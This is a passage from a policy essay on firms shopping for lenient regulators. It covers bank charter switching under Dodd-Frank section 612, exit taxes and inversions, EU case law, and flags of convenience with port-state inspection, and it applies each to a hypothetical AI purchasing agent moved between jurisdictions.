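To get around this, Rezende needed something that makes banks switch but has no bearing on how safe they are, and chose the fees. Fee schedules have kinks and jumps. In New York in 2012, the yearly fee rose from about $13,000 to about $37,000 as a bank's assets passed $50 million, though a bank with $51 million is hardly riskier than one with $49 million. Actual fees also depend on ratings, which would distort the comparison, so Rezende calculated what each bank would have paid if fees depended only on assets. One equation uses these fees to predict whether a bank switches. A second predicts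 whether it gets a rating of 3 or worse, allowing for hidden traits that affect both switching and ratings. Both equations adjust for assets so that the fees do not simply reflect bank size.

In this model, switching cuts the chance of a rating of 3 or worse from about 12% to almost zero for a typical national bank, and from about 14% to almost zero for a typical state bank. The unobserved traits that lead banks to switch are also associated with worse ratings, whereas they would be associated with better ratings if only the healthiest banks were switching.

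"Almost zero" is probably too strong. A simpler calculation without the fees gives a drop of about 7 percentage points for national banks and 9 for state banks, and Rezende concedes that most of the difference comes from the mathematical form of the larger model. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. However, state banks with a 1 were more likely to slip to a 2 if they switched, though supervisors treat those two ratings much alike.

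If switching gives a bank a better rating than it deserves, banks that switch should fail more often than others with the same rating, and they did. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched in the previous four years were about three times as likely to fail by 2012 as those that had not. Among banks rated 2, they were about 50% more likely to fail. In a fuller model that adjusts for finances as well as ratings, banks that had recently switched had a 0.74% yearly chance of failure, compared with 0.27% for those that had not. Rezende claims only that the switchers' ratings seem to have been too favorable, not that switching caused them to fail.

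### The case for letting banks switch

*Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003), which studied the banks' performance rather than their ratings, reached a more favourable view. It found signs that supervisors specialise, so that a bank with a new strategy can do better under a different supervisor. Some banks also seemed to be getting away from examiners who wanted a "quiet life", with as little work as possible.

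An earlier version of the study, *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (Rosen 2001), reports that banks were more likely to switch when their risks were changing a lot, whether up or down. Banks that were cutting their risks also switched, which suggests that permission to gamble was not the only motive. Switchers' return on equity rose from 9.98% in the year before the switch to 11.43% in the year after.

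In the 2005 study, which covers a longer period, profits rose only after switches made from 1992 onwards. Failures did not seem to rise along with profits. Given their condition when they switched, about 0.30% of the banks that moved between 1992 and 2001 would have been expected to fail within five years. The actual figure was 0.17%, a difference too small to mean much.

### The same bank under two supervisors

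Both economists had to account for banks choosing to switch supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) studies banks that switch without choosing to. For many state banks, the state and either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve take turns conducting examinations, in a fixed rotation every 12 or 18 months. Because a bank cannot pick whose turn it is, a consistent difference in its ratings between the two supervisors should come from the supervisors.

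Federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, and some began to adjust before the federal examiners' next turn. State examiners were especially lenient with the largest banks in their state, which also pay the largest fees. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the stricter examiners reduced new lending. States with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures, but comparing the same banks as examiners rotate does not rule out other causes for that difference between states.

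These findings conflict less than they seem to. Rosen found higher profits after switches made from 1992 onwards, but followed those banks only to 2004, and few banks failed in those years. A bank with a gentler supervisor can hold less capital and earn more, which looks like an efficient match in a good decade. Rezende's data include the crisis that began in 2007. Even so, when Rezende left ratings out of the calculation, switchers were not clearly more likely to fail than other banks. Switchers may therefore have been roughly as sound as other banks but had better ratings than they deserved.

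Rezende found that banks got better ratings by switching between state and national charters in either direction. Softer state supervision could explain the improvement for banks that moved to a state charter, but not for those that moved to a national one. Perhaps supervisors went easy on newcomers to attract them, or perhaps they were slow to discover the banks' problems, as with Silverton and Vineyard. We can't tell which from the rotation, because it leaves out national banks.

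We also don't know whether competition between supervisors weakened supervision as a whole. A supervisor afraid of losing banks may go easier on those that stay, and comparing banks that switched with banks that stayed would miss that. A Cato Institute commentary points out that most countries have a single bank supervisor and many had a crisis anyway, including Britain, where Northern Rock had no other supervisor to switch to. A crisis can therefore happen without competition between supervisors, though competition could still have made the American one worse.

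### Section 612, step by step

Congress acted before most of this evidence was available. Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids the receiving authority to admit certain banks, rather than ordering banks to stay where they are.

The ban covers moves between national and state charters, in either direction. It applies while a bank is under a cease-and-desist order, another formal enforcement order or a memorandum of understanding (a less formal written commitment to fix a problem) on a "significant supervisory matter". The *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and Conference of State Bank Supervisors, 2012) interprets the ban as covering every formal enforcement action, and leaves the agency that signed a memorandum to decide whether it concerns a significant matter. A final enforcement action by a state attorney general also blocks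 a state bank from taking a national charter. State banks can still move between the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, as Colonial did in 1997.

A bank that applies to switch supervisors must send a copy of its application to both its current and its prospective federal supervisor. The current supervisor must then tell the prospective one about any case that it expects will soon lead to an order or a memorandum, and share its files on the matter. An unfinished case does not block the switch.

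There is also an exception for banks already under an order. The prospective federal supervisor can write to the agency that issued the order and propose a plan to address the problem. The plan should cover how far the bank has complied, which requirements the new supervisor will keep, why it would drop any others, and when it will check the rest. The old agency has 30 days to object. If it objects, the ban stands. Otherwise the switch can go ahead, and the new supervisor has to carry out the plan.

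In 2012, the supervisors expected such exceptions to be rare. They had in mind banks that had already largely fixed the problem, or whose circumstances had changed, for example through new owners or managers. They also promised to keep a bank's old rating and corrective programme in place after a switch.

This would probably not have kept Colonial at the OCC unless the OCC had already issued an order, because a planned downgrade is not an order. But the duty to disclose might have helped Alabama and the FDIC. Separate guidance from July 2009, a few weeks before Colonial closed, is broader. It calls for supervisors to consult one another before they admit a bank that has a rating of 3 or worse or is about to get one.

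### United Texas Bank

United Texas Bank, in Dallas, used the exception in 2026. In August 2024 the Federal Reserve and Texas's banking department had ordered it to repair its controls against money laundering, after examiners found serious gaps in its dealings with foreign banks and cryptocurrency customers. In November 2025, with the order still in force, the bank applied for a national charter. It had a business reason to apply. In a press release carried by TMCnet (2026), the bank lists the powers the charter would give it, including custody of digital assets and infrastructure for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to a currency.

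The OCC approved the switch on 15 May 2026. Its *Corporate Decision #1375* (2026) applies the statutory test, noting that the OCC had sent its notice and plan to the Federal Reserve and to Texas, and that both had replied with no objection. Within three business days of switching, the bank had to agree to a new order with terms "substantively similar" to the old ones. Before switching, it also had to set stricter terms for its foreign bank customers. But the decision does not explain why this bank deserved a rare exception. It does not claim that the bank had largely fixed its problems or that its circumstances had changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) also gave no reasons when it announced that it had no objection.

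Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr disagreed publicly. In *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he argued that supervisors should rarely grant an exception "unless there are compelling reasons to do so", and that the argument for this request was not compelling. He cited the seriousness of the bank's problems with money laundering and terrorist financing. His standard is stricter than the statute, which requires a notice, a plan and no objection, and is closer to what the supervisors promised in 2012.

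The switch took effect on 12 June, and the new order followed four days later. The order requires quarterly progress reports, a compliance officer with full autonomy, and better checks on customers and suspicious activity, according to Orrick's *Texas bank consents to OCC BSA/AML order as part of national charter* (2026). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the new order appears to omit the old one's separate requirements on corporate governance, including who is qualified to sit on the board. She asked the OCC to explain the omission and revoke the charter.

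The bank faced friction in leaving. It waited seven months, where Rosen found that a few weeks was normal, and most of its obligations still applied after the move. It is too early to tell whether it escaped anything, because that depends on how strictly the OCC enforces the new order. Still, the main safeguard in section 612 is the old supervisor's power to object, which protects nobody if that supervisor is unwilling to use it. Making both agencies publish their reasons would add little work and would make it harder to waive an objection quietly.

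### The same rule for AI agents

Suppose B's regulator has opened a case about the cooking oil, and the firm wants to hand its purchasing agent over to a new company in E. An AI version of the bank rule might look like this.

| Step | Banks under section 612 | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| What blocks the move | A formal order or a significant memorandum | A serious incident or enforcement case that is still open |
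| Notice | The bank sends its application to both federal supervisors | The firm tells the regulators in B and E before the transfer |
| The file | The old supervisor discloses pending cases and opens its files | B passes on the complaints, the agent's logs and its own findings |
| Exception | The new supervisor proposes a plan and the old one has 30 days to object | E proposes how it will finish the case and B has 30 days to object |
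| After the move | The old rating and corrective programme stay | Any limit B has set, such as a cap on orders, stays until E has examined the agent |

Blocking a move because a case is open would be stricter than section 612, which lets a bank leave during an investigation as long as the new supervisor is told about it. For example, a rule that covered open cases would stop OpenAI from moving its headquarters out of California while the state's lawsuit against it is pending, but a close copy of the bank rule would not, because a pending lawsuit is not a final enforcement action.

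There is a good argument for the stricter version. A company can often tell that an order is coming, and if only the order can stop it from moving, it will leave beforehand, as Colonial seems to have done. But a regulator could then keep any company from leaving by opening a case and never closing it. A time limit would help, perhaps giving B six months to issue an order or let the firm leave. "Serious" also needs a definition, which should cover a hundred poisoned diners but probably not one bad batch of cooking oil. If the firm only wants to rent servers in E while it stays answerable in B, then B needs a copy of the logs but has no reason to stop the move.

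A firm can't easily hide an open case from the regulator that opened it, but many regime shoppers won't have one. Take the earlier example of 40 regime shoppers and 60 harmless firms, and suppose that open cases hold back 60% of the shoppers and 10% of the harmless firms. The harmless firms that still move add $324 million (360 × 0.9) and the shoppers that still move subtract $320 million (800 × 0.4), for a net gain of $4 million. Free exit loses $440 million, so the rule is much better than that, but B would do almost as well by stopping everyone.

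Giving the new supervisor the old one's file may be more useful than blocking the move. Silverton and Vineyard kept good ratings for a while partly because the new supervisor examined them late or did not know what the old one knew. E's regulator would know even less, since it may never have seen a purchasing agent like this one. Copying B's rules would not be enough either, because Agarwal and colleagues found that state and federal examiners treated the same banks differently under the same rules.

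### Where the comparison fails

Section 612 works because a bank cannot switch without a new charter. Congress only had to tell a few officials not to grant one, and a bank without a charter or deposit insurance would soon lose its business.

Most AI developers and deployers need no licence. The firm in B can set up a company in E, give it the software and wind down the old business. Nobody in E has to approve the move, so B has nobody to send its objection to. The firm could even leave the original agent in B as evidence and run a copy in E, which a bank cannot do with its loans.

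Congress also has authority over every American supervisor's power to admit a bank, but no legislature has authority over both B and E. If E wants the firm's jobs, B cannot make E wait 30 days before admitting it. American supervisors share a rating scale and have long exchanged information about banks, whereas AI agents have no common rating that could stay in place after a move. B may also have good reasons not to send trade secrets and restaurants' purchasing records to a government it does not trust.

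The rule therefore suits cases where the mover needs something from the receiving side. The EU could bind its members' AI regulators much as Congress bound the bank supervisors, and Congress could do the same for American states. A government that buys AI services, or runs a testing scheme that companies want to join, can ask applicants about open cases and turn some away. A private marketplace can also ask, and can turn away an agent that a rival marketplace is still investigating. Licensing every AI developer would extend the rule much further, but that would be an enormous step to take to police departures.

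If the firm doesn't need anyone's permission to leave, B has blunter options. It can intervene directly, as China did with its order on Manus, or it can let the firm go but charge it for leaving or impose duties that continue afterward.

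## Exit charges and duties that continue after a move

Most of the experience with exit charges comes from tax law.

### The European exit tax

An exit tax applies to a gain that a company has made but not yet turned into cash. Suppose the firm in B wrote its own purchasing software. The software's value for tax purposes is zero, because the firm deducted the programmers' wages as it paid them, but a buyer would now pay $20 million for it. B would tax the gain if the firm sold the software. But if the firm moved its tax residence to E before the sale, E would collect the tax instead, perhaps at a lower rate, even though the programmers did all the work in B.

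Article 5 of *Council Directive (EU) 2016/1164* (Council of the EU, 2016), usually called the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, has generally required EU countries to close this gap since 2020. A company that leaves owes tax on the market value of its assets at the time of exit, less their value for tax purposes. At a tax rate of 25%, the firm would owe $5 million to B. The charge applies when a company moves its tax residence, or moves assets or a business between its head office and its branches, and the home country loses its right to tax them.

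If E is also in the EU, the firm can pay in instalments over five years. B may charge interest, and may ask for a guarantee if there is a real risk of not being paid. The remaining instalments fall due early if the firm sells the software, takes it outside the EU or goes bankrupt. E normally has to accept B's valuation as its starting point, so that it doesn't tax the same gain again. The Council of the EU also exempted some temporary transfers, such as those a bank makes to meet capital requirements.

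The European Parliament explains the rule as a response to companies that move their residence or assets to a low-tax country solely to cut their tax bill. But every company with a gain pays when it moves, whatever its reasons, and the amount is unrelated to harm. The rule would therefore be a poor way to discourage regime shopping among AI agents, since a careful developer with a valuable model would owe a lot, while a careless deployer that rents its model and owns little more than a customer list would owe almost nothing.

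### The American rule on inversions

In a simple inversion, an American company sets up a new foreign parent company, and its shareholders swap their shares for shares in the parent. The staff and offices stay where they are. Several large companies moved their legal home to Bermuda this way around 2000, and Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code.

The accounting firm KPMG (2022) lists three conditions. A foreign company must acquire substantially all of the American company's property. The American company's former owners must end up with at least 60% of the foreign company because of their stakes in the American one. The group must also lack substantial business activities in the new parent's country, which Treasury regulations define as at least 25% of the group's staff, assets and income.

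If the old owners hold 80% or more of the foreign parent, the United States taxes it as an American company, so the move brings no tax benefit. Between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the American company cannot use losses, or most credits, to reduce the tax on its gains from moving property abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Inversions* discusses a special tax that senior insiders may also owe on their share-based pay. Below 60%, section 7874 does not apply.

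These thresholds effectively require a merger with a sizable foreign company. If the American company is worth *A* and the foreign company is worth *F*, the American company's old owners hold *A*/(*A* + *F*) of the merged company. Their share falls below 80% only if *F* is more than a quarter of *A*, and below 60% only if *F* is more than two thirds of *A*. The company cannot dilute its old owners by selling new shares in a public offering related to the deal, because the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 7874* (2011) excludes those shares from the calculation.

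Companies looked for foreign partners large enough to keep their own shareholders' stake in the merged company under one of the thresholds. When Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, combined with the Irish company Covidien in 2015, its old shareholders received about 70% of the new parent. Pfizer's planned merger with Allergan would have left Pfizer's shareholders with about 56%, just under the lower threshold of 60%. In April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would not count shares that a foreign company had issued in recent takeovers of American companies. That would have pushed the Pfizer shareholders' stake above 60%, and the two companies called off the merger within two days.

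### What firms did about the charges

Research on inversions suggests that a charge affects both whether and when companies leave. American shareholders generally owed capital gains tax when their company inverted, even under the older rules. Mihir Desai and James Hines found in 2002 that inverting companies' shares typically stood at 88% of their average over the previous year. Companies apparently waited until a low share price would reduce the tax. Their share prices still rose by 1.7% on average when they announced the move, so investors thought it was worth the cost.

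The charge also fell on people who had not made the decision. Anton Babkin, Brent Glover and Oliver Levine found in 2017 that inversions tended to benefit chief executives and tax-exempt or foreign shareholders, while many long-standing taxable shareholders lost out. An AI exit charge could have the same problem if a developer's managers chose the move and its employees, paid partly in shares, bore the cost.

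The number of moves that section 7874 prevented is harder to estimate. Mergers largely replaced simple paper moves, and inversions became rare after 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* notes that the 2017 tax act contained several provisions to discourage inversions. But the same act cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which removed much of the reason to leave. Johannes Voget's 2011 study of multinationals that moved their headquarters suggests that raising the home country's tax on foreign profits by ten percentage points would increase the number of moves by more than a third.

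The American rule may still be a better model for AI oversight than the European one, because it depends on how much of a firm's staff and business has moved. Suppose the firm in B sets up a company in E with the same owners, gives it the agent and sends two of its forty staff there. Under a copy of section 7874, B would go on treating the company in E as its own. If half the staff and business moved too, it would not. President Biden's budget for 2022 proposed a stricter test, which would also have treated a company as American if its managers ran it from the United States. An equivalent test for an agent would depend on where the people who can change or stop it are based.

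B can enforce such a rule only if the firm keeps some assets or business there. The United States can enforce section 7874 because inverted companies keep large businesses in the country. If the firm leaves nothing in B, B can still classify it as a domestic company but has no practical way to enforce the rule.

### Langdock moves its parent to Germany

Langdock, a Berlin start-up, sells companies a platform for using AI models and building agents. In March 2025 its chief executive, Lennard Schmidt, said that a move to the United States was "still on the table", according to Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025). In September 2026 the company instead moved its parent company from the United States to Germany, which cost millions, according to Euronews.

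The lawyer Martin Steiger describes Langdock's new structure in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (Steiger, 2026). An American company, Langdock Inc., had owned all of the German company that runs the service. A German holding company, originally a shelf company, took over those shares. Langdock says founders and employees based in Europe now hold 80% of the parent, but Steiger finds it unclear who ultimately controls it or what happened to the American investors' stakes.

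It is not clear who received the millions. Some presumably went to lawyers and advisers. The American tax authorities may well have received the largest part, because an American company that hands over shares in a subsidiary generally owes tax on their rise in value. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on a gain of $20 million would be $4.2 million. Section 7874 would probably not have been an obstacle even if the old owners kept more than 80%, since Langdock seems to have most of its business in Germany.

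The company moved for commercial reasons. It wants to become a large European cloud provider, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026) reports that it plans to build its own data centre in the name of digital sovereignty. Steiger had also drawn attention to its American ownership three months earlier, which was awkward for a company that sells European compliance. Yet the same German company still runs the service, and Steiger and Andreas Von Gunten's podcast episode *KI-Dienst Langdock* lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI among its suppliers. US authorities can no longer serve a CLOUD Act warrant on an American parent, but they could still serve one on those suppliers.

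Langdock's move therefore probably changed little about its customers' legal protection. Codesphere, a software company, made a similar move with advice from the German law firm YPOG. A charge on gains would treat both companies the same as a developer that moved to escape safety rules.

Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026) explains that German start-ups often put themselves under an American parent company in early funding rounds, but rarely do so just before going public, mainly because of tax. A charge on gains grows with a company's value, so it encourages founders to choose a regime early, before anybody knows whether their product is dangerous.

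### What European courts allow

If B and E are both in the EU, companies have a right to establish themselves in either, and three European Court of Justice judgments limit what B can charge.

In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a company in Britain, which required almost no starting capital, and applied to open a branch in Denmark, where they planned to do all their business. Denmark refused because the couple were avoiding its minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner. The court ruled against Denmark. It held that choosing the country with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse, and that creditors could see they were dealing with a British company. Denmark could still act against fraud.

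This freedom may soon become easier to use. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed "EU Inc.", a common company form open to firms of every size. *EU Inc. Opens the Door to a European Delaware* (Duval, 2026) objects that such a company could register in one country and operate in another, and that the law of the first country would fill any gaps in the common rules. Duval mainly worries about works councils and collective bargaining, but a deployer could use the same freedom to choose its company law.

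The confectionery group Cadbury Schweppes had two finance subsidiaries in Dublin, where they paid 10% tax, and Britain demanded another £8.6 million from the parent. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), the court held that a company may set up a subsidiary abroad to pay less tax, and that Britain could tax the subsidiary's profits only if the arrangement was "wholly artificial". That depends on facts such as whether the subsidiary has premises, staff and equipment. Under this test, a clerk in E who approves every order on the screen would seem weak evidence that the arrangement is genuine.

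In *National Grid Indus* (2011), a Dutch company moved its management to Britain while it held a loan with an unrealised currency gain of about 22 million guilders. The court let the Netherlands fix the exit tax at departure, but found it disproportionate to demand immediate payment in full. The Netherlands had to offer the company the option of paying later, with interest if Dutch law provided for it. In a later case the court accepted payment over five years, which the directive then adopted.

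Together these rulings would make a flat fee for leaving B hard to defend, since it would penalise companies for using a right. B could more easily defend requiring the same insurance or bond from every deployer, including those that stay. If E is outside the EU, B has much more freedom.

### Duties that outlast the move

Some obligations continue without any new law. If the agent bought the bad oil in March and the firm leaves in June, the restaurant in D keeps its claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, generally lets individuals, but not businesses, seek compensation for up to ten years after a product goes on the market. It could therefore help a poisoned diner but not the restaurant. Both would have difficulty collecting the money from a firm that has emptied its bank account in B.

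Insurance can help, but many professional policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the firm cancels its policy in June and the restaurant complains in August, the insurer owes nothing. Doctors who leave a practice have the same problem and often buy "tail" cover, which pays for later claims about earlier work. B could require such cover for two years after a move, but the firm might not be able to buy it, since some insurers have started to exclude AI from their liability policies.

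With a bond, a bank or insurer promises to pay if the firm doesn't, and then tries to recover the money from the firm. The guarantor has to be independent of the firm. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up costs. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, with over $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding.

None of this is much use without evidence. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but many disputes last longer, and a purchasing agent may not count as high-risk. B could require the firm to leave a sealed copy of its logs with a third party until the time limit for claims has passed. The logs will contain customers' commercial secrets, so access should require a court order or an open case.

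Finally, the restaurants need their data. If the agent stops working on a Friday, they lose their order histories and perhaps their standing orders for Monday. The firm could have a duty to give 60 days' notice, keep the agent running in the meantime and hand over the data in a usable format. This would cost the firm little and matter more to most restaurants than any payment to B's treasury.

### How large should the bond be?

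Assume the firm serves 200 restaurants in D and the agent spends $10,000 a month for each. All the other figures are invented too.

| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the year before the move | 200 × $10,000 × 12 | $24 million |
| Unusable goods | 0.5% of orders | $120,000 |
| Claims still unpaid at departure | Half of these | $60,000 |
| A hidden fault | 50 restaurants each lose a month's budget | $500,000 |
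| Chance of such a fault | 5% | – |

On average, the firm will leave $85,000 of claims behind ($60,000 plus 5% of $500,000). A bond of that size would cover less than a sixth of the losses if the hidden fault exists, which is when the restaurants most need it. B should therefore ask for $560,000. The hidden fault accounts for most of that sum because one agent makes the same mistake for many customers, whereas human buyers usually make different ones.

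If a guarantor charges 3% a year, a two-year bond costs the firm $33,600. If the firm has to deposit cash instead, it needs $560,000, which is more than the $480,000 it would earn in a year from a 2% commission on orders. A bond of this size would still not cover the claims if the oil poisoned a hundred diners and each claimed $20,000.

The bond also distinguishes between harmful and harmless firms better than the flat charge discussed earlier, which could stop the harmless ones first. A firm that intends to pay its debts loses only the $33,600, while one that hoped to leave its debts behind also loses the $85,000, on average, that it would have saved by doing so. But the bond covers only harm from before the move, so it doesn't address the risk that a firm moves to E to run a riskier agent.

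B would also have to collect the bond before the firm starts work, as mining regulators do before issuing a permit, because a firm that can leave without permission will not buy a bond when it leaves.

### Incumbents, small firms and new arrivals

Ordinary exit taxes already apply to AI companies, but nobody seems to have proposed an exit charge specifically for AI. The main objections to such charges therefore come from other industries.

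One objection to exit charges is that they protect large companies, which can afford a bond that would bankrupt a smaller competitor. There is good evidence for this. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that when Texas tightened its bonding rules for oil and gas producers, small firms produced less and much of the production shifted to larger ones. But the small firms also did less environmental damage after the change, and the larger firms had better environmental records. Part of the small firms' advantage had apparently been that they could go bankrupt and leave the damage to others. AI may be different, since the agents responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and OpenAI is a large firm. A bond that grows with the number of customers would at least avoid charging a firm that serves ten restaurants as much as one that serves ten thousand.

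Small firms may also be unable to leave because they have valuable shares but no cash. Germany taxes some founders who move abroad on the gain in their shares, as if they had sold them. CMS's *Relocation of residence abroad* (2024) points out that the tax is generally due at once, even though no sale has raised the money to pay it, and that founders must provide security if they want to pay in instalments. The obvious remedy is to collect the tax when the owner sells. KPMG (2026) reports that Germany allows this without interest in some cases, though generally not for moves outside the EU and its close partners. Waiting makes the tax harder to collect, but demanding it at once may force a founder to sell part of a company that is doing nothing wrong.

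An exit charge may also deter companies from coming. If the firm sees a one-in-ten chance of someday leaving B and owing $5 million, it will count that as a $500,000 cost of starting there. The same chance of paying for the bond adds only $3,360. European governments have reason to worry about this. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (EIB, 2025) cites estimates that about 10% of the EU's fast-growing young companies move abroad, and that nearly 30% of its start-ups worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States.

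Those figures don't show that exit taxes kept anyone away, and American experience suggests that the effect can be small. A founder who didn't expect to be able to leave the American tax system later could have incorporated in a tax haven from the start. In 2013, Eric Allen and Susan Morse found that few of the American multinationals that had recently gone public had done this. But the United States offers investors, customers and skilled staff that are hard to find elsewhere, so a small country that hopes to attract its first AI developers should probably avoid large exit charges and ask for a bond instead.

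## Flags of convenience and port inspection

Shipowners can choose their oversight regime about as freely as anyone, and few of them pay much to change it. Governments first tried to limit this choice by requiring a real connection between a ship and the country that registers it. When that did little, some governments agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports.

### Why a ship needs a flag

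No country governs the high seas, so international law puts each ship under the authority of the country that registers it, the flag state. The flag state must supervise the ship's safety and the crew's working conditions, and it may protect the ship against other governments. A ship without a flag has no such protection, so any navy may board it on the high seas. Ordinary banks and insurers also refuse to do business with it.

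The UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), describes two kinds of register in *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*. A closed register admits only ships with ties to the country through their owners or crew. An open register also admits ships that foreigners own or control, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience.

An American company that registers a ship in Liberia can hire sailors from almost anywhere at international wages, and it pays Liberia a yearly tax based on the ship's size instead of its profits. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American-flagged ship cost about 2.7 times as much to run as a foreign-flagged one, mainly because its crew cost more.

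Liberia earns the registration fees and the yearly tax. Its costs are low because the ship never has to visit and a private company runs the register from an office in Virginia. The income can matter a great deal to a poor country, and during Liberia's civil wars it made up a large share of government revenue. If the ship sinks, the oil will probably wash up on another country's coast. Liberia is in much the same position as country E in the purchasing agent example.

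Most of the world's shipping is now registered under foreign flags. *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), puts the world fleet's carrying capacity at 2.5 billion tons at the start of 2026. Of that, 447 million tons were registered in Liberia, 350 million in Panama and 318 million in the Marshall Islands, or about 45% in total. Few of the owners live in those countries. According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), Greek owners had 88% of their capacity under foreign flags, and Japanese owners 84%.

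Some countries with high costs have responded by loosening their own rules. In the late 1980s Norway and Denmark each opened a second, international register, where owners could employ foreign sailors on cheaper terms.

### The genuine link

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each country set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between the country and the ship. It doesn't define the link or set any consequence for lacking one.

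The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted these words in *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) Case* (1999). The Saiga was a tanker with a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Ukrainian crew and the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. It was selling fuel to fishing boats off West Africa in October 1997 when Guinean patrol boats fired on and seized it. A Guinean court convicted the captain of customs offences. Saint Vincent sued, and Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because the ship had no genuine link with Saint Vincent.

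The tribunal ruled against Guinea and awarded Saint Vincent about $2.1 million. It held that the link is meant to make flag states supervise their ships more effectively, and that other countries cannot challenge a registration for lacking it. A country that thinks a flag state is neglecting a ship can report the facts to that state, which must investigate but also collects the ship's registration fees.

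The judges chose this narrow reading because, if any coastal country could reject a flag by questioning a ship's link to its flag state, sailors could lose their protection at the moment a patrol boat opened fire. The tribunal kept to its reading in 2014, when Guinea-Bissau objected that the Virginia G, a tanker flying Panama's flag, had neither a Panamanian owner nor a Panamanian crew. A stricter reading would also have affected many ships. Treves, a judge of the tribunal, observed that the ships in five of its early disputes had all changed flag at least once and had only modest ties to their flag states.

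Governments had tried to define the link in the 1986 UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. It was to take effect once 40 countries with at least 25% of world tonnage had joined, but IMO counted only 15 by March 2020. Its terms were also mild. A flag state could require either some national ownership or some national crew, and had wide discretion over how much. Liberia is one of the 15, so states with open registers probably didn't see the convention as much of a threat.

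The genuine link requirement did little to restrain owners because the flag state decides whether a link exists, and it loses a customer if it decides there is none. An owner can often satisfy a register by setting up a local company with no staff. The American rule on inversions also depends on whether a company does real business in its new home, but the country losing the company decides. If E admitted AI firms only if they had a "genuine link" with E, the restaurants in D would have little reason to feel safer.

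### Inspection in port

In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (the Paris MoU). It now has 28 members, including Canada, though the others suspended Russia in 2022. Members inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. The inspectors mostly apply international treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions, so a ship faces roughly the same standards in Rotterdam and Piraeus.

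Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency explains in *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026) that every ship that calls in the region has a risk profile, which a database recalculates daily. The profile depends on the ship's type, age and flag, the records of the company that runs it and the organisation that certified it, and the faults and detentions that inspectors recorded in the past 36 months.

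A ship's risk profile determines when its next routine inspection is due. A high-risk ship is due six months after its last inspection, a standard one after 12 months and a low-risk one after 36. Some events, such as a collision on the way into port, can trigger an inspection at any time.

The inspector starts with the certificates, checks that the crew has repaired earlier faults, and looks at the bridge, the deck, the engine room and the galley. If something seems badly wrong, the inspector does a more detailed inspection. High-risk ships and older tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships get a longer inspection anyway, and have to stay in port until it ends.

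If the inspector finds a fault that clearly endangers people or the environment, the ship may not leave until the crew has fixed it, except to go to a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection, but the lost time usually costs more. A ship that could earn $15,000 a day loses $75,000 if the repair takes five days.

If inspectors repeatedly detain a ship, it loses access to every port in the region. A first ban lasts at least three months and a second at least 12. After a third, the owner has to wait 24 months and then show, among other things, that the ship's flag and the company running it both have good records. If the owner can't, the ban becomes permanent. Owners can appeal against detentions and bans, and can claim compensation.

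A ban stays in force if the ship changes its flag or owner. A shipowner is still free to change flags, but the port's inspectors will recognize the ship, so the owner can't escape a bad record the way Colonial Bank may have hoped to by moving to a new supervisor.

### Grading the flags

Inspection results also affect the flag states. The Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, *Port State Control*, puts each flag with at least 30 inspections in the past three years on a white, grey or black list, depending on how many of those inspections led to a detention.

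Let *N* be the number of inspections, *p* the share of detentions that the members consider acceptable, which they have set at 7%, and *z* a constant of 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty. The two limits are:

Black limit = *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

White limit = *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. The square root measures how much the number of detentions would vary by chance, and the 0.5 is a small correction because detentions come in whole numbers.

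Panama-flagged ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A 7% detention rate would mean about 401 detentions, with a standard deviation of 19.3. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives a margin of about 32, so the limits are 433 and 369. Panama had 338 detentions, which is below the lower limit, so it is on the white list.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White limit | Black limit | List |
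|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | 26 | 46 | Black |
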